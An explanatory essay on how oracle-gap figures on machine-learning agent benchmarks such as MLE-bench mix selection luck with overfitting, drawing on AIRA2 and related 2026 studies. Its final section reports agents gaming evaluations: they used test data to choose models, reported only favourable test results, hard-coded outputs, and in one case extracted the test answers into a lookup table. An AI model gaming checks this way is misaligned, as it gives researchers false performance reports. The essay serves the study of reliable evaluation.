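MLE-bench gives agents 75 past Kaggle competitions in machine learning. An agent produces many candidate submissions and enters the one with the best validation score. Because the benchmark's operators hold the test answers, researchers can also measure how the agent would have done if it had entered the submission with the best test score. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Toledo and colleagues in which this "oracle" choice raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points.

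Such a difference is easily mistaken for the amount of overfitting. It is what Schneider and colleagues call test regret, and it has two parts:

oracle gap = (highest test score − test score of the truly best submission) + (test score of the truly best submission − test score of the chosen one)

The first part is luck in the test scores. The second is, on average, the accuracy lost by not choosing the best submission.

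Suppose an agent chooses among ten classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and the test set has 1,000 examples. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The classifier chosen by validation score averages 80% on the test, but the highest of ten independent test scores averages about 82%. The oracle gap is about two points even though the agent could not have chosen better. If the classifiers made correlated mistakes, the gap would be smaller but would not disappear.

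Even the second part need not come from a long search that exploited the validation set, because a small validation set can misrank two submissions on its first use. Researchers could remove the luck by making the oracle choice on half of the test examples and comparing the submissions on the other half.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues investigated how much of the problem comes from the way agents evaluate their own work. In earlier systems, agents split the data and reported their validation scores themselves. Their system, AIRA2, uses the same split for every candidate: 80% of the labelled data for training, 10% for scoring candidates during the search and 10% for the final choice. A separate program calculates the scores, and the agents have access only to the training labels. The researchers call this Hidden Consistent Evaluation.

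They ran the agent on 30 of the competitions and measured its percentile rank, roughly the percentage of human entrants it would have beaten:

| Evaluation | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed and hidden | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| By the agents themselves | 56.8 | 56.3 |

These figures work out to advantages of 15.0 and 19.7 points, although the paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4. With the new protocol, the oracle gap was about four points at 24 hours and slightly less at 72. Results kept improving even when the researchers made the final choice with the same data that had guided the search, and using the separate 10% for that choice made little difference. They conclude that the "overfitting" in earlier work came from noisy evaluation, not from memorizing the data.

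The small difference between the two ways of choosing is good evidence that the search had not adapted much to its own validation data. But both sets contain 10% of the labelled data, so ordinary noise affects both choices to a similar degree. Validation scores can also become steadily more optimistic while test results rise. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that true overfitting could become a problem with more computing.

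The new protocol fixed the splits, hid the labels, moved the scoring outside the agents' control and added a separate set for the final choice, all at once, so its large advantage does not show how much damage noise alone had done. One failure the researchers describe came from a bug rather than noise; the bug gave perfect validation scores regardless of the split.

Inconsistent splits can sometimes help. Schneider and colleagues report that Lévesque, tuning classifiers on 118 data sets, got better test results by drawing a new split for each setting, and worse ones by reserving extra data for the final choice. New splits add noise to comparisons, but they also stop the search from adapting to the peculiarities of one split. Which effect is larger may depend on the kind of search.

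Part of the disagreement is about terminology. If agents score each candidate on a different split, the winner may have scored highest because its split was easier. Hambardzumyan and colleagues call this evaluation noise, but it is also validation-score overfitting, because selection inflates the winner's score and the excess disappears on fresh data. When all candidates share one split, none can win by having an easier split.

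Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, also found that the oracle gap depends on how the agents work. When agents made repeated attempts with no knowledge of earlier ones, the gap was 6.8 percentile points. For one agent working continuously for 24 hours, it was 1.9. They suggest that the single agent reused the same validation procedure, which made its scores more comparable. They also varied the number of agents, on a set of 14 competitions:

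| Set-up | Percentile when chosen by validation | Percentile when chosen by test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 66.5 | 69.3 | 2.8 |
| One agent that can delegate work | 63.6 | 67.4 | 3.8 |
| Three agents in parallel | 67.8 | 71.8 | 4.0 |
| Three agents exchanging messages | 58.9 | 68.6 | 9.7 |

Going from one agent to three in parallel raised the oracle result by 2.5 points but the validation-chosen result by only 1.3. More submissions would raise the highest test score even if none were truly better, so some of that difference is probably luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for the last row, where the oracle result is lower than for three agents working separately, yet the validation-chosen result is almost nine points lower. The agents probably passed over submissions that were really better. The 95% intervals extend roughly two to five points either way, so the smaller differences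 between rows may be due to chance.

### When agents can reach the answers

Frozen test scores are informative only if the test data stay separate. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) first gave agents the original code and data of published scientific benchmarks, including the test sets. The agents gamed the evaluation on five of 12 tasks. Some used test data to choose models or hyperparameters, some reported only favourable parts of the test, and some hard-coded the final outputs.

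In the main study, the agents received only training and validation data, and a separate agent scored their finished models on the hidden test set. A third agent inspected the records and found no cheating. At least one of four agents improved on the published best model in each of 20 benchmarks, by between 1.1% and 64.4%. Each of those figures is the best of four test scores, so the smallest may be partly due to luck. Individually, Claude Opus 4.6 fell below the published model on two benchmarks and OpenAI's Codex on four. The results show that agents can make real improvements, but Zhong and colleagues don't report validation gains alongside the test gains, so readers can't tell how much validation scores exaggerated them.

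Hiding the labels does not help if the answers are available elsewhere. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 on 20 research tasks in another benchmark, where it beat the best published result on 11. When they read the code, they found problems with five of the 11. For a set of questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the original data, extracted the test answers and built a lookup table, which gave it a perfect score. Four of the six clean results were for properties of small molecules. The agent trained its models for these from scratch, and its errors were 8% to 29% lower than the published ones.
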